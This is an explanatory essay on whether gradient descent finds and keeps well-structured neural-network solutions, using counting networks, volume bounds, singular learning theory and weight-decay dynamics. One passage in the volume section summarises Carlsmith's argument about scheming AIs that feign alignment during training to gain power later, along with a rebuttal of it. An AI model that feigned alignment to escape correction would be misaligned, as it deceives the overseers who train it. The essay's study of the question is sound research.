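# Does gradient descent find and keep well-structured solutions in neural networks?

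## What a well-structured solution is, and the three questions about training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Usually a great many settings of the weights match the examples equally well, but they can compute the outputs in very different ways. Some compute each intermediate result once and use it wherever it applies, as a careful programmer would. Others are closer to a collection of narrow rules that together happen to produce the right behaviour.

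Some researchers think that well-structured solutions are a tiny minority of the possible weight settings, and that ordinary training misses them or drifts away from them unless something keeps it there. Others think that training tends towards simple solutions by itself, or that the structure is there but people have looked for it in the wrong way. The disagreement matters in practice because two networks with the same test scores may still differ in how they handle unfamiliar inputs and how easily further training can change them.

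### Weights, loss and two kinds of space

In the simplest kind of neural network, numbers pass through layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds an adjustable number called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the function that a ReLU network computes as a surface made of flat pieces joined together. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which changes how the pieces fit together.

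Write $\theta$ for the complete list of weights and $f_\theta(x)$ for the output on an input $x$. The loss, $L(\theta)$, measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers on the training data, for instance as an average squared error. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves all of them a small step downhill:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

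where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random sample of the examples at each step, which is cheaper and adds some noise. Researchers then try the network on test data, examples that played no part in training. A network that does well on them has generalised; one that has only stored its training answers has memorised.

A network with 150 weights has a 150-dimensional parameter space, in which each point is one setting of all the weights. Function space is the set of input-output behaviours that the network can represent. Each point in parameter space gives one function, but many different points give the same one. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the simplest reasons for this. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so ten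 neurons can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders without changing the function. Multiplying the weights coming into a ReLU neuron by any positive number and dividing the weights going out by the same number also leaves the output unchanged. The solution set, meaning all the weight settings that fit the data, therefore includes continuous families of settings.

Gradient descent changes a network's weights, but the basic loss depends on the weights only through the outputs. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. If training favours well-structured solutions, the preference must come from the starting point, the path training takes, the network's architecture, or an extra term added to the loss. Anything that makes a learner favour one solution over others that fit equally well is called an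 inductive bias.

### Two networks that add

Consider the example of a network that has to output the total number of objects in a small collection, such as a few pencils, some pens and a handful of erasers. Its inputs are three counts, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and ten on-off switches, one for each category of object (stationery, poultry, fruit and so on). Exactly one switch is on, and the right answer is always $a+b+c$. The network has one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons and 150 weights, counting the neurons' biases.

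One solution, the one-adder network, uses a single neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c)$ and passes the result on. This takes four weights, and every other weight in the network is zero.

The patchwork network has a separate neuron for each category. Neuron $i$ computes

$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-100+100\,s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the switch for category $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. With the switch on, the hundreds cancel and the neuron gives the total. With the switch off, the sum is zero or below as long as the total does not exceed 100, and the neuron gives zero. Adding up the ten neurons produces the right answer by way of sixty non-zero weights.

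The two networks give the same answers for totals up to 100. When the total is 110, the one-adder network still outputs 110, but the patchwork network outputs 200 because each of the nine neurons that should be off adds 10. The patchwork network also needs more retraining when the task changes. If every object now counted double, the one-adder network would need a change to one outgoing weight, which it could learn from examples about pencils alone. The patchwork network would need ten such changes, and examples about pencils wouldn't correct its answers about poultry.

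A well-structured (or well-factored) solution computes each reusable part once and keeps independent parts separate. A patchwork solution, or bag of heuristics, consists of many narrow rules that together fit the data. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call the two extremes unified factored and fractured entangled representations. A fractured entangled representation splits one concept into disconnected copies ("fractured") and lets unrelated concepts interfere with one another ("entangled"). A unified factored representation does neither. They compare fractured entangled representations to spaghetti code, full of copied and pasted logic. The patchwork network is fractured but, within its range, not entangled, because no category's rule disturbs another's.

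Kumar and colleagues report a real counterpart to the counting example. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to total 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They take this as clear evidence that the model used different procedures for different objects. It is suggestive, but a single adder would make the same mistake if an earlier step got the number of geese wrong. GPT-4 no longer makes the error, but a patchwork of separate procedures would also answer correctly if it covered enough cases, so only examining the model's internals could show which it uses.

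Two neural networks can compute the same function with very different internals. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows this in small networks that compute XOR, a function that is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. It compares the networks' internals by measuring how similar the neurons' activity is for each pair of inputs. In networks with more neurons than the task needs, these patterns of similarity could be almost uncorrelated even when the networks computed an identical function. For networks with one hidden layer, the paper proves that a broad class of function-preserving changes to the weights alters the internals in only three ways, by adding features, duplicating them or rescaling them. It also gives conditions under which choosing the solution with the smallest weights removes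 this ambiguity in the internals.

### Simple, modular, sparse, readable

People who write about well-structured networks often don't distinguish between four properties. The function may be simple, meaning its behaviour has a short description. The implementation may be modular, meaning it divides into parts with strong connections inside and weak ones between. It may be sparse, with few non-zero weights. It may also be interpretable, meaning people can understand how it works. The one-adder network has all four properties, which makes them easy to confuse.

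Simplicity belongs to the function and modularity to the implementation. Give the counting network a second job, to report whether the objects are alive. Let $t$ be the total, at least 1, and let $s$ be 1 for living things and 0 for the rest. A tidy network would keep one neuron for $t$ and another for $s$. A mixed network can instead compute

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(t+s), \qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s),$$

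and recover the total as $(u+v)/2$ and the other answer as $(u-v)/2$. Both answers are as simple as before, but each neuron now takes part in both jobs, and damage to either one spoils both answers. The mixed network is sparse as well: if five of the ten categories are alive, it has twenty non-zero weights out of 160. Few connections do not guarantee separate parts.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found the same thing in trained networks that draw pictures. They used several methods to prune the networks to the same number of weights, then nudged the remaining weights one at a time to see whether the picture stayed recognisable, as judged by an AI model. Three standard methods scored zero on all three test pictures, while a method that removes duplicate neurons scored above zero on every picture. A picture that stays recognisable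 is only indirect evidence that a network has separate parts, but the difference in scores is hard to attribute to sparsity because the pruned networks had the same number of weights.

Modularity can also occur without the other properties. The patchwork network is highly modular because its ten circuits (parts that each carry out one identifiable computation) never touch until the output. But the circuits repeat the same computation, and the network has fifteen times as many non-zero weights as the job requires. If its ten adders were replaced with ten unrelated lookup tables, it would stay modular, but its function would become complicated. A high modularity score therefore shows that a network's parts are separate, which is only half of what "well-structured" means. The other half, which the score doesn't measure, is whether the network uses one part for every case that needs it.

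Readability is a separate property because it depends on the reader. The essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* uses a small causal diagram in which the season affects the rain and the sprinkler, and both of those wet the pavement. The diagram looks easy to understand, but if its labels are replaced with random strings, nobody can tell what it is about, even though the mathematics is unchanged. Similarly, if the one-adder network's inputs were unlabelled, a reader could see that it adds three numbers but not what they count. A commenter fairly objected that five unlabelled parameters are still much easier to work out than five thousand. A small implementation may also be readable without being modular, since a reader can unscramble the mixed network with pencil and paper.

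Compression does not quite capture good structure either. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest encoding of a behaviour may not let us separately vary everything we might later want to change.

### How small, whether training enters, whether it stays

The claim that training doesn't find or keep well-structured solutions involves three questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

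How small is the well-structured subset? Do and colleagues express this as a ratio of volumes in parameter space:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{volume of well-structured settings with loss at most }\varepsilon}{\text{volume of all settings with loss at most }\varepsilon}.$$

Their test of structure is whether each unit depends directly on only a few others. Taken literally, this requires many weights to be exactly zero, and the set of networks that meet this condition has no volume, just as a line has no area. A useful measure of the subset's size therefore needs a threshold for how close to zero is close enough, and the size will depend on that threshold.

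Does training enter the subset? A tidy solution may exist without SGD ever reaching it, or as Do and colleagues put it, "existence is not emergence." A small volume doesn't prove that the solution is out of reach, since, as they also note, a tiny region can still capture many training runs if the slopes around it lead there. But there is some evidence that volume matters. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, compared SGD with drawing weights at random and keeping the draws that fit the training data. The two methods arrive at particular functions with roughly similar probabilities. However, the one-adder and patchwork networks compute the same function, so this result doesn't show which of them SGD is more likely to find.

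Does training stay in the subset once it is there? This question applies only after training has reached the subset, or when someone sets the weights to a well-structured solution and continues training from there. Training normally starts from random weights, which are outside the subset. In the counting network, a random start makes all 150 weights non-zero, each neuron responds to a mix of counts and switches, and the answers are wrong, so the network is neither well structured nor a solution.

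Do and colleagues took a network with well-organised internals, kept its pattern of connections, redrew the remaining weights at random and trained it again. The new internals were only partly organised, so keeping the wiring alone was not enough to recover a fully organised network.

Starting training inside the subset doesn't always test whether the network stays there, either. If the one-adder network answers every training question exactly, the squared error on each example is zero, and so is the gradient. Plain gradient descent and SGD then leave the weights where they are. Moving them takes wrong labels, new data, or an added term such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Whether a network keeps its structure will depend on which of these are present once the loss is low.

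### The main positions

Kumar and colleagues argue that SGD produces disordered internal structure by default. They compared networks trained by SGD with networks that people had bred by selecting images they liked. Both kinds produced the same images, but the SGD-trained networks were far more disordered internally. The researchers suspect that large language models have the same problem. They question "representational optimism", the assumption that good performance comes with good internal structure, but they do not claim that SGD always produces disorder.

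A second camp argues that training favours simple solutions. Valle Pérez (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that random weights are exponentially more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones. To test how such a bias affects learning, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs to a yes-or-no function, which leaves about $2\times10^{19}$ functions that fit. A learner that picks among those at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity did well on simple targets, and networks with a weaker bias did clearly worse. Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity by how far the list of outputs compresses, so the result is good evidence about which function training finds, but it gives no direct reason to expect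 a network to use one adder rather than ten.

The order may also be real but hidden by the choice of basis, meaning the directions along which one reads a network's activity. The mixed network, for example, looks tangled when read neuron by neuron but is perfectly tidy after one addition and one subtraction. Kumar and colleagues tried other directions on their own networks, and the disorder remained. Their result is a weaker answer to this objection for language models, which may store more features than they have neurons (superposition).

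Others conclude that order must be imposed. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) add a term to the loss that rewards internal activity a second network can compress and reconstruct. They report that the resulting networks produce nearly identical pictures with much more regular internals. They accept that standard training leaves networks disordered, but they keep gradient descent and treat the disorder as a problem a better training objective could fix.

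Freeborn takes a middle position, the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. He proposes that deep learning systems often capture real regularities in their subject, but in weakly unified fragments that are each reliable locally. For example, a network might have one adder for things on a desk and another for things in a farmyard.

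## Theory: how much of the space is well structured

Do and colleagues give an explicit upper bound on the share of low-loss weight settings that are well structured. The bound shrinks rapidly as a network gets wider or deeper, and they offer it as a reason why making networks bigger tends to produce fractured solutions. Their proof has errors that are hard to repair, and a separate body of theory gives reason to expect the opposite, since simple solutions take up far more of parameter space than their number would suggest. In small worked examples, networks that apply one rule to many cases take up more of the space than networks with a separate rule for each case, but networks that keep unrelated jobs apart have no comparable advantage.

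### A bound from counting arrangements

Suppose a network has $L$ hidden layers of $W$ neurons each, and its task requires $P$ primitives. Primitives are the elementary computations from which the network builds its answer. In the proof, a well-structured network gives each primitive its own neuron in the first hidden layer and leaves the remaining neurons inactive. The first primitive can go to any of the $W$ neurons, the second to any of the other $W-1$, and so on, so there are $W!/(W-P)!$ arrangements. Each arrangement takes up at most some volume $V$ of parameter space.

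Networks in general can also compute the primitives in later layers, or carry redundant copies of them. Allowing each primitive $W$ positions in each of the $L$ layers gives $W^{PL}$ arrangements, and the proof assumes that each of these occupies a volume of at least $V$. Dividing one total by the other cancels $V$ and leaves

$$\rho \le \frac{W!}{(W-P)!\;W^{PL}}.$$

With three primitives, two layers and six neurons per layer, the numerator is $6\times5\times4=120$ and the denominator is $6^6=46{,}656$, so at most 0.26% of the solutions are well structured. With twelve neurons per layer, the bound is 0.044%, about six times smaller. Adding a third layer to the six-neuron network divides the bound by 216.

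Do and colleagues print a different formula as their result, because the last line of their proof multiplies by an extra $W^P$ without justification, which changes the exponent from $PL$ to $P(L-1)$. This makes the bound 0.56 instead of 0.0026 for the six-neuron network, and 0.76 for twelve neurons. With two layers, the printed bound rises towards 1 as the network widens, although Do and colleagues claim that it falls to zero. Their table of predictions follows the formula with $PL$ for two and three primitives, but matches neither formula from four primitives on. For four primitives the table gives $1.7\times10^{-5}$, while the formula with $PL$ gives $2.4\times10^{-8}$ and the printed one gives $1.0\times10^{-4}$.

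Do and colleagues also claim that the well-structured share of the space approaches 1 at the best architecture, so that training must end in a well-structured solution. For three primitives, the best architecture is the six-neuron, two-layer network, and their table gives an upper bound of 0.0026 on its share. Even an upper bound of 1 wouldn't support the claim, because the share could still be any value.

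The argument still fails with the corrected exponent. A neuron that holds a redundant copy of a primitive needs particular weights, while an inactive neuron's weights can vary freely. Arrangements with many copies should therefore tend to occupy less volume than $V$, rather than at least $V$, so the denominator may be far too large. The proof also counts networks with inactive neurons whose incoming weights are arbitrary. Such neurons violate the paper's definition of a well-structured network, in which every unit depends directly on only a few others.

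Alongside the theory, Do and colleagues trained small networks to draw combinations of three stripe patterns and checked how often each first-layer neuron came to track a single pattern. This happened most often at the predicted width of six. The result is some evidence that narrow networks organise themselves more readily, but the experiment measured the fraction of training runs that ended in an organised network, not a fraction of volume. It also used only ten runs per architecture, and the caption describes the figure as a placeholder.

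### A share needs a measure

Networks with exact zeros take up no volume, so the ratio depends on the tolerance for counting a weight as zero. Suppose that weights range evenly between −1 and 1, and that a weight counts as zero if it lies within $\delta$ of zero. Then $k$ particular weights are all zero in a fraction $\delta^k$ of the space. The one-adder network from the counting example has 146 zeros among its 150 weights, so networks with those zeros occupy $10^{-146}$ of the space at a tolerance of 0.1 and $10^{-292}$ at a tolerance of 0.01.

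The choice of which weights must be near zero matters even more. The nine spare neurons have almost no effect on the output if their outgoing weights are close to zero, whatever their incoming weights are. We can therefore require only 20 weights to be near zero: those nine outgoing weights, the adder's weights on the ten switches, and its bias. The fraction at a tolerance of 0.01 then rises from $10^{-292}$ to $10^{-40}$. These are fractions of all weight settings, not of the solutions alone, but the fraction of solutions depends on the same choices.

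A ReLU neuron's weights can be rescaled without limit, so solution sets extend to infinity. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, points out that this makes literal volume not very meaningful, and that one fix is to weight each region by how likely the random starting weights are to fall in it.

Counting without a measure is also a problem in a debate about the goals of AI systems. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses whether an AI might pretend to be aligned during training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting such schemers is that a very wide variety of goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, so most of the possible models that score well in training would be schemers. This argument treats all high-scoring models as equally likely. Carlsmith warns against confusing it with the claim that a schemer's algorithm is simpler, and estimates that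 a simpler goal would save very few parameters, perhaps 50 in a model with a trillion.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same style of counting would prove that neural networks cannot generalise, because the great majority of functions that fit the training data fail on new data. Mingard and colleagues' networks did well on simple targets even though a vast number of bad functions also fitted the training data, so such a count can be badly misleading. The reply undermines the count, but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. To show that, we would need to know something about how strongly training favours different goals.

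### The local learning coefficient

Solutions that fit the data equally well can differ enormously in volume. For example, suppose a loss depends on only two weights, $x$ and $y$, each between −1 and 1. The loss $x^2+y^2$ is zero only at the point where both weights are zero, whereas $x^2y^2$ is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its solutions form a cross.

For the first loss, the settings with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$. For the second, they fill a band around both arms of the cross, with area $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(1+\tfrac12\ln(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)$.

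| Loss at most | Area for $x^2+y^2$ | Area for $x^2y^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.03 |

The cross has about 700 times the area of the disc at the first threshold and about 10,000 times at the second. Making the threshold a hundred times stricter shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the cross's area by a factor of only 7.

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes this difference with two numbers. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out, the volume of near-optimal settings has the form

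$$v(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\bigl(\ln(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)^{m-1}$$

when $\varepsilon$ is small. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is its multiplicity. The disc has $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$, while the cross has $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$. A lower $\lambda$ means that more near-optimal settings survive as the threshold tightens. Applying the same definition only to the neighbourhood of one solution gives the local learning coefficient.

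In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Murfet gives a simple rule for many cases. If the loss near a solution looks like a sum of $k$ squares, then $\lambda=k/2$, however many other weights the network has. Each square stands for one independent condition the weights must meet, so $\lambda$ is half the number of conditions.

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every weight setting and raises or lowers each one according to how well that setting predicts the data. If two solutions fit $n$ examples perfectly, the odds in favour of the neighbourhood with the lower coefficient, $\lambda_1$, over the one with the higher coefficient, $\lambda_2$, grow roughly as $n^{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}$. Any preference for simplicity comes from the geometry, with no added penalty for complexity.

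### One adder against ten

Suppose the counting network's training data has many varied examples in each of the ten categories, with totals from 1 to 99. If the nine spare neurons in the one-adder network have biases negative enough to keep them off, their weights can all change slightly without affecting the network's output.

To weigh the three counts correctly, the adder's outgoing weight times each of its three incoming count weights must equal 1, which gives three conditions. The adder's bias and the switch weight must also cancel in each category, which gives ten more. There are 13 conditions in total, so $\lambda=6.5$.

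In the patchwork network, each neuron handles one category and must meet its own three conditions on the counts and one on the bias and switch. That makes 40 conditions in total, and $\lambda=20$. In general, $k$ separate adders that divide the categories between them must meet $3k+10$ conditions, so each extra adder raises $\lambda$ by 1.5.

| How the network adds | Conditions | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
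| One adder for all categories | 13 | 6.5 |
| Two adders, each for five categories | 16 | 8 |
| Ten adders, one per category | 40 | 20 |
| Ten neurons, all on for every category, each supplying a tenth of the total | 13 | 6.5 |

With 1,000 examples, the formula gives odds of about $10^{40}$ to 1 in favour of the single adder over the patchwork. It omits constant factors, but these would have to be enormous to reverse the result. One of them, the greater number of orders in which the patchwork's neurons can appear, helps the patchwork by a factor of only 362,880. In this case, a volume argument favours the network that reuses its adder, the opposite of what Do and colleagues' bound would suggest.

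The advantage appears only when there are enough examples to test each of the patchwork's duplicated rules separately. Hebbar explains that each training example can impose at most one condition. With a single example per category, both networks have exactly ten conditions to meet, and their coefficients are equal.

The last row of the table shows a second limit. If ten neurons are on for every input and each supplies a tenth of the answer, only their combined output has to be right, so there are still 13 conditions. Volume therefore penalizes using different rules for different cases, but not spreading one rule over many neurons.

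### Why simple functions can have tangled internals

Keeping separate jobs apart is a different matter again. Suppose a network has to report two positive quantities, such as the number of objects $p$ and their total price $q$. A tidy network gives each quantity its own neuron. A mixed network instead computes

$$u=2p+q,\qquad v=p+2q,$$

and recovers the answers as $p=(2u-v)/3$ and $q=(2v-u)/3$.

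All these neurons are always on, so the ReLU has no effect and the hidden layer acts as a linear layer. One can therefore turn the tidy network into the mixed one gradually, by blending a little more of each quantity into the other neuron and adjusting the outgoing weights to keep the output exactly right at every step. The number of conditions stays the same, so the learning coefficient does too.

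Organised networks are a thin slice of this family of solutions, because two of their four blending numbers must be zero, while all four can vary in mixed networks. Do and colleagues are therefore right that organised networks are rare for this kind of tangling, although their bound does not establish it.

For the same reason, the bias towards simple functions that Valle Pérez and Mingard and colleagues describe doesn't guarantee modular internals. The tidy and mixed networks compute the same function, so the bias doesn't favour either one.

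A more refined theory can distinguish between ways of computing the same function. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. They make the table slightly unreliable, so that whenever the computer simulating the machine looks up an entry, it has a small chance of reading the wrong value. The error probabilities form a continuous space in which each ordinary program is a point, and the geometry around that point depends on how the program works.

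For each possible error $i$ and input $x$, let $g_i(x)$ be the number of ways in which making that error once spoils the answer. Murfet and Troiani show that the curvature of a close stand-in for the loss, $H$, is

$$\frac12\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\bigr],$$

where $w_i$ measures the chance of error $i$ and the right-hand side is an average over inputs. If a single error never matters, the surface is flat in its direction. Two errors that never matter on the same input have no joint effect on the curvature.

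One worked example is a program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. For six short strings and two steps of computation, there are 30 possible errors, and the surface curves in only four directions. Another 24 directions are flat because no single error in them changes an answer, and the last two are flat because they combine errors whose effects cancel. Most of the program's rule table could therefore be slightly unreliable without much harm.

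Two of their general results bear on structure. The first concerns a program that sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each with separate rules. An error in one set of rules never affects the other group, so the joint curvature between the two sets is zero. Separate parts are therefore recognisable in the geometry, but the geometry doesn't necessarily favour them. The patchwork counting network also has zero joint curvature between its parts, because no two of its ten neurons are ever on together, yet its learning coefficient is three times that of the single adder.

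The second result concerns programs that correct their own errors. If a program still gives the right answers after any $C$ errors from a chosen set of $d$, and only those errors can occur, its learning coefficient is at most

$$\lambda\le\frac{d}{2(C+1)}.$$

The classic way to make a computation robust is to repeat each step several times and take a majority vote. A low coefficient would then be associated with redundancy rather than good structure, because a well-structured program computes each part once. The result also applies only if the chosen errors exclude any that the program cannot correct, such as a mistake in writing down the final answer.

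Murfet and Troiani conclude that a Bayesian learner can prefer one program to another that computes the same function. Whether it would prefer the more readable one is an open question, which Levine raises for networks that add numbers in a cycle, like hours on a clock. Researchers who analyzed such networks found that they use a tidy method based on sine and cosine waves. Levine considers a region around one of these tidy solutions and asks whether every perfect solution with the lowest learning coefficient in that region must use waves in the same way. The smallest case worth checking is a cycle of five numbers and a network with nine hidden neurons. A counterexample would show that the geometrically simplest solutions are not always the readable ones, even in a very small network.

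### Does training follow volume?

These comparisons apply to trained networks only if training tends to end up in the larger regions. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) examine this idea, known as the volume hypothesis, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. According to the hypothesis, the network's architecture makes simple functions abundant, and the training method only has to find low-loss settings without favouring some regions out of proportion to their size.

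One way to test the hypothesis is to look for solutions without gradient descent. Scherlis and Belrose describe experiments in which Chiang and colleagues (2022) drew weights at random until they fit the training data, a method called Guess & Check. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. This is good evidence that gradient descent isn't the only source of the bias towards solutions that generalise, at least on problems easy enough to solve by guessing.

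Random guessing is hopeless for larger networks. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that random starting weights have about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, yet training found that model. This estimate isn't directly comparable to Do and colleagues' 0.26%, which is a share of solutions rather than of all possible weight settings. We can't infer much from either number about which solutions training can reach without some account of how training moves through the space.

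Scherlis and Belrose made their estimate by starting from the trained weights, moving away in random directions, and recording how far they could go before the model's predictions changed by a set amount. A region in millions of dimensions can be extremely long in a few directions that random sampling almost never hits, so a plain average of the samples is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They reduced this error by sampling flatter directions more often, but they acknowledge that they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth.

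A further experiment compared two image classifiers that both fitted their training data, one trained normally and the other "poisoned" by also being rewarded for poor performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network generalised worse and, as the hypothesis predicts, ended up with the smaller volume, although it had the larger volume for much of training. This supports a link between volume and generalisation, but the two networks behaved differently, so it doesn't test whether volume favours one internal structure over another.

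Another of their results fits less well with singular learning theory. As they made the allowed change in predictions smaller, the volume shrank at about the rate expected if every weight were separately constrained. They saw no sign of the slower shrinkage that a low learning coefficient should produce. They suspect this is because they measured changes in predictions rather than in loss, or because they weighted the volume by the distribution of starting weights, which limits how much flat directions can contribute.

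Hebbar found more direct reasons for doubt in very small networks, with about 20 weights and four training examples. Neither the simplicity of the circuit nor the number of free directions around a solution reliably predicted which solution training would find. In later tests on very small datasets, networks with more spare weights were less likely to reach the solutions with extra flat directions. Hebbar guessed that sharper solutions had become more common. If so, training could be more likely to find one of many small, disorganised solutions than a single organised one with a large volume. These results are preliminary and come from tiny problems, but they concern the step that the theory leaves out.

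Murfet told Filan that this step, from Bayesian learning to gradient descent, has no rigorous justification so far. Scherlis and Belrose think the strictest form of the volume hypothesis, in which gradient descent samples solutions exactly as a Bayesian learner would, is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent settles much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so it does not spread over a low-loss region as a Bayesian learner would. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up somewhere in a region is proportional to the region's size. That would be enough to favour the single adder over the patchwork. But the tidy and mixed networks lie in the same connected region, so which kind training produces would depend on its starting point and path.

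## Theory: what gradient descent preserves and where it drifts

Freeborn argues that the path training takes favours patchwork solutions. The mathematics supports part of this argument, because plain gradient descent cannot change a patchwork solution that fits its data exactly. Weight decay and noise can change it, but often in ways that have little to do with good structure.

### The argument from stable patchwork

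Freeborn gives three reasons to expect patchwork solutions. They are available, because a network flexible enough to memorise random labels can also fit its data with a collection of loosely related rules. They are easy to discover, because gradient descent makes small local improvements and may find rules that cover many cases before it finds one that covers all of them. They are stable, because once the loss is low, training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise. He allows for exceptions, since weight decay can add that pressure if the task has a simple regularity that the network can represent, and designers can build constraints such as symmetries into the architecture.

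But stability preserves a zero-loss network with one adder just as well as it preserves a patchwork. It keeps whichever solution training reaches first, so the argument for expecting patchworks in particular depends on how easy they are to find.

### A curve of equally good solutions

A very small example shows what "stable" means here. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the loss is

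$$L=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2.$$

Every point on the curve $ab=1$ is a perfect solution, including $a=b=1$ and $a=4,\ b=0.25$.

Gradient flow is the idealised version of gradient descent in which the steps are infinitely small. Here it gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-(ab-1)\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-(ab-1)\,a.$$

Therefore $a^2$ and $b^2$ always change at the same rate, so the imbalance $a^2-b^2$ never changes. A network that starts at $a=4,\ b=0.25$ never moves. One that starts at $a=4,\ b=0$ ends close by, at about $a=4.008,\ b=0.2495$. One that starts with small weights, $a=0.1,\ b=0.05$, ends at about $a=1.002,\ b=0.998$.

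Weight decay removes the imbalance. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2-b^2)=-2\lambda\,(a^2-b^2),$$

so the difference shrinks exponentially. The weights end up equal and slightly too small, at $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, which is 0.995 for $\lambda=0.01$.

Noise can have a similar effect. Gradient descent takes steps of a finite size $\eta$, and each step multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2(ab-1)^2$. Without noise, this shrinking stops once $ab=1$. If the training labels fluctuate around the right answer, the error never stays at zero, so the shrinking continues. With $\eta=0.01$ and fluctuations of typical size 1, $a^2-b^2$ halves roughly every 7,000 steps, and the network drifts towards $a=b=1$.

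This drift leads to a part of the curve where the loss is flatter. The trace of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measures the total curvature. On the curve it equals $a^2+b^2$, which is 16.06 at the unbalanced solution and 2 at the balanced one.

However, both solutions do the same computation in the same way, so the drift changes the scale of the weights but not the structure. For weight decay or noise to improve structure, the well-structured solutions must have smaller weights or lie in flatter regions of the loss, and training must be able to reach them.

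### Where weight decay leads

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Muşat, 2025) proves that a network that already fits its training data stays arbitrarily close to the set of zero-loss solutions if weight decay is weak enough. Gradient flow never increases the sum of the loss and the weight penalty, so the loss can never exceed the initial penalty, which is small when the decay is weak. Near the solution set, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the set, so only weight decay moves the network along it. The network therefore moves along the set in the direction that shrinks its weights fastest.

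Muşat illustrates this with a model that computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and is trained on a single example, $1+1=2$. Starting at $(-1,1)$, the weights reach about $(0,2)$ within ten steps. These weights give the correct answer for the example, but the first number has no effect on the output. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights to about $(1,1)$, which adds any two numbers. This works only because the smallest weights that fit the example match the intended rule. If the intended rule had been to double the first number, the same example would have led to the same weights, which would have been wrong.

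The proof assumes a smooth network with at least as many weights as training outputs, a zero-loss solution, gradient flow, and weight decay that approaches zero. It also assumes that the path avoids singular points, where small changes to the weights cannot adjust all the training answers independently. Muşat justifies this last assumption by noting that singular points take up no volume. But the one-adder counting network is a singular point when there are enough training examples. Its weights must meet 13 conditions, so small changes to them can alter its answers in only 13 independent ways, far fewer than 100 examples would require. The theorem describes movement along the solution set, but not arrival at a solution like this one.

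The counting network also shows how training with weight decay can get stuck. The squares of the weights add up to 4 in the one-adder network and 200,040 in the patchwork, so the weight decay penalty is much smaller for the single adder. Yet weak decay would not turn the patchwork into a single adder. To merge two rules, a neuron would have to start responding to a second category. It would respond first to the largest totals, making those answers too big, and the neuron that already handles that category could not correct them without making its answers for smaller totals wrong. Every route out of the patchwork therefore raises the loss, and with weak enough decay, gradient flow cannot cross that barrier. In this case Freeborn's stability argument holds even with weight decay. Stronger decay, noise or larger steps might get the network across.

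Weight decay does better at separating unrelated jobs. If the network that reports two quantities, $p$ and $q$, gives each its own neuron, the squared weights add up to 4. The mixed version, with neurons for $2p+q$ and $p+2q$, cannot get below about 6.7 however its neurons are rescaled. A zero-loss path connects the two networks, and weight decay moves the mixed one back to the one with separate neurons. But weight decay does not separate linear neurons (ones without a ReLU) that compute $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt2$, because their squared weights also add up to 4.

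### Two identical neurons

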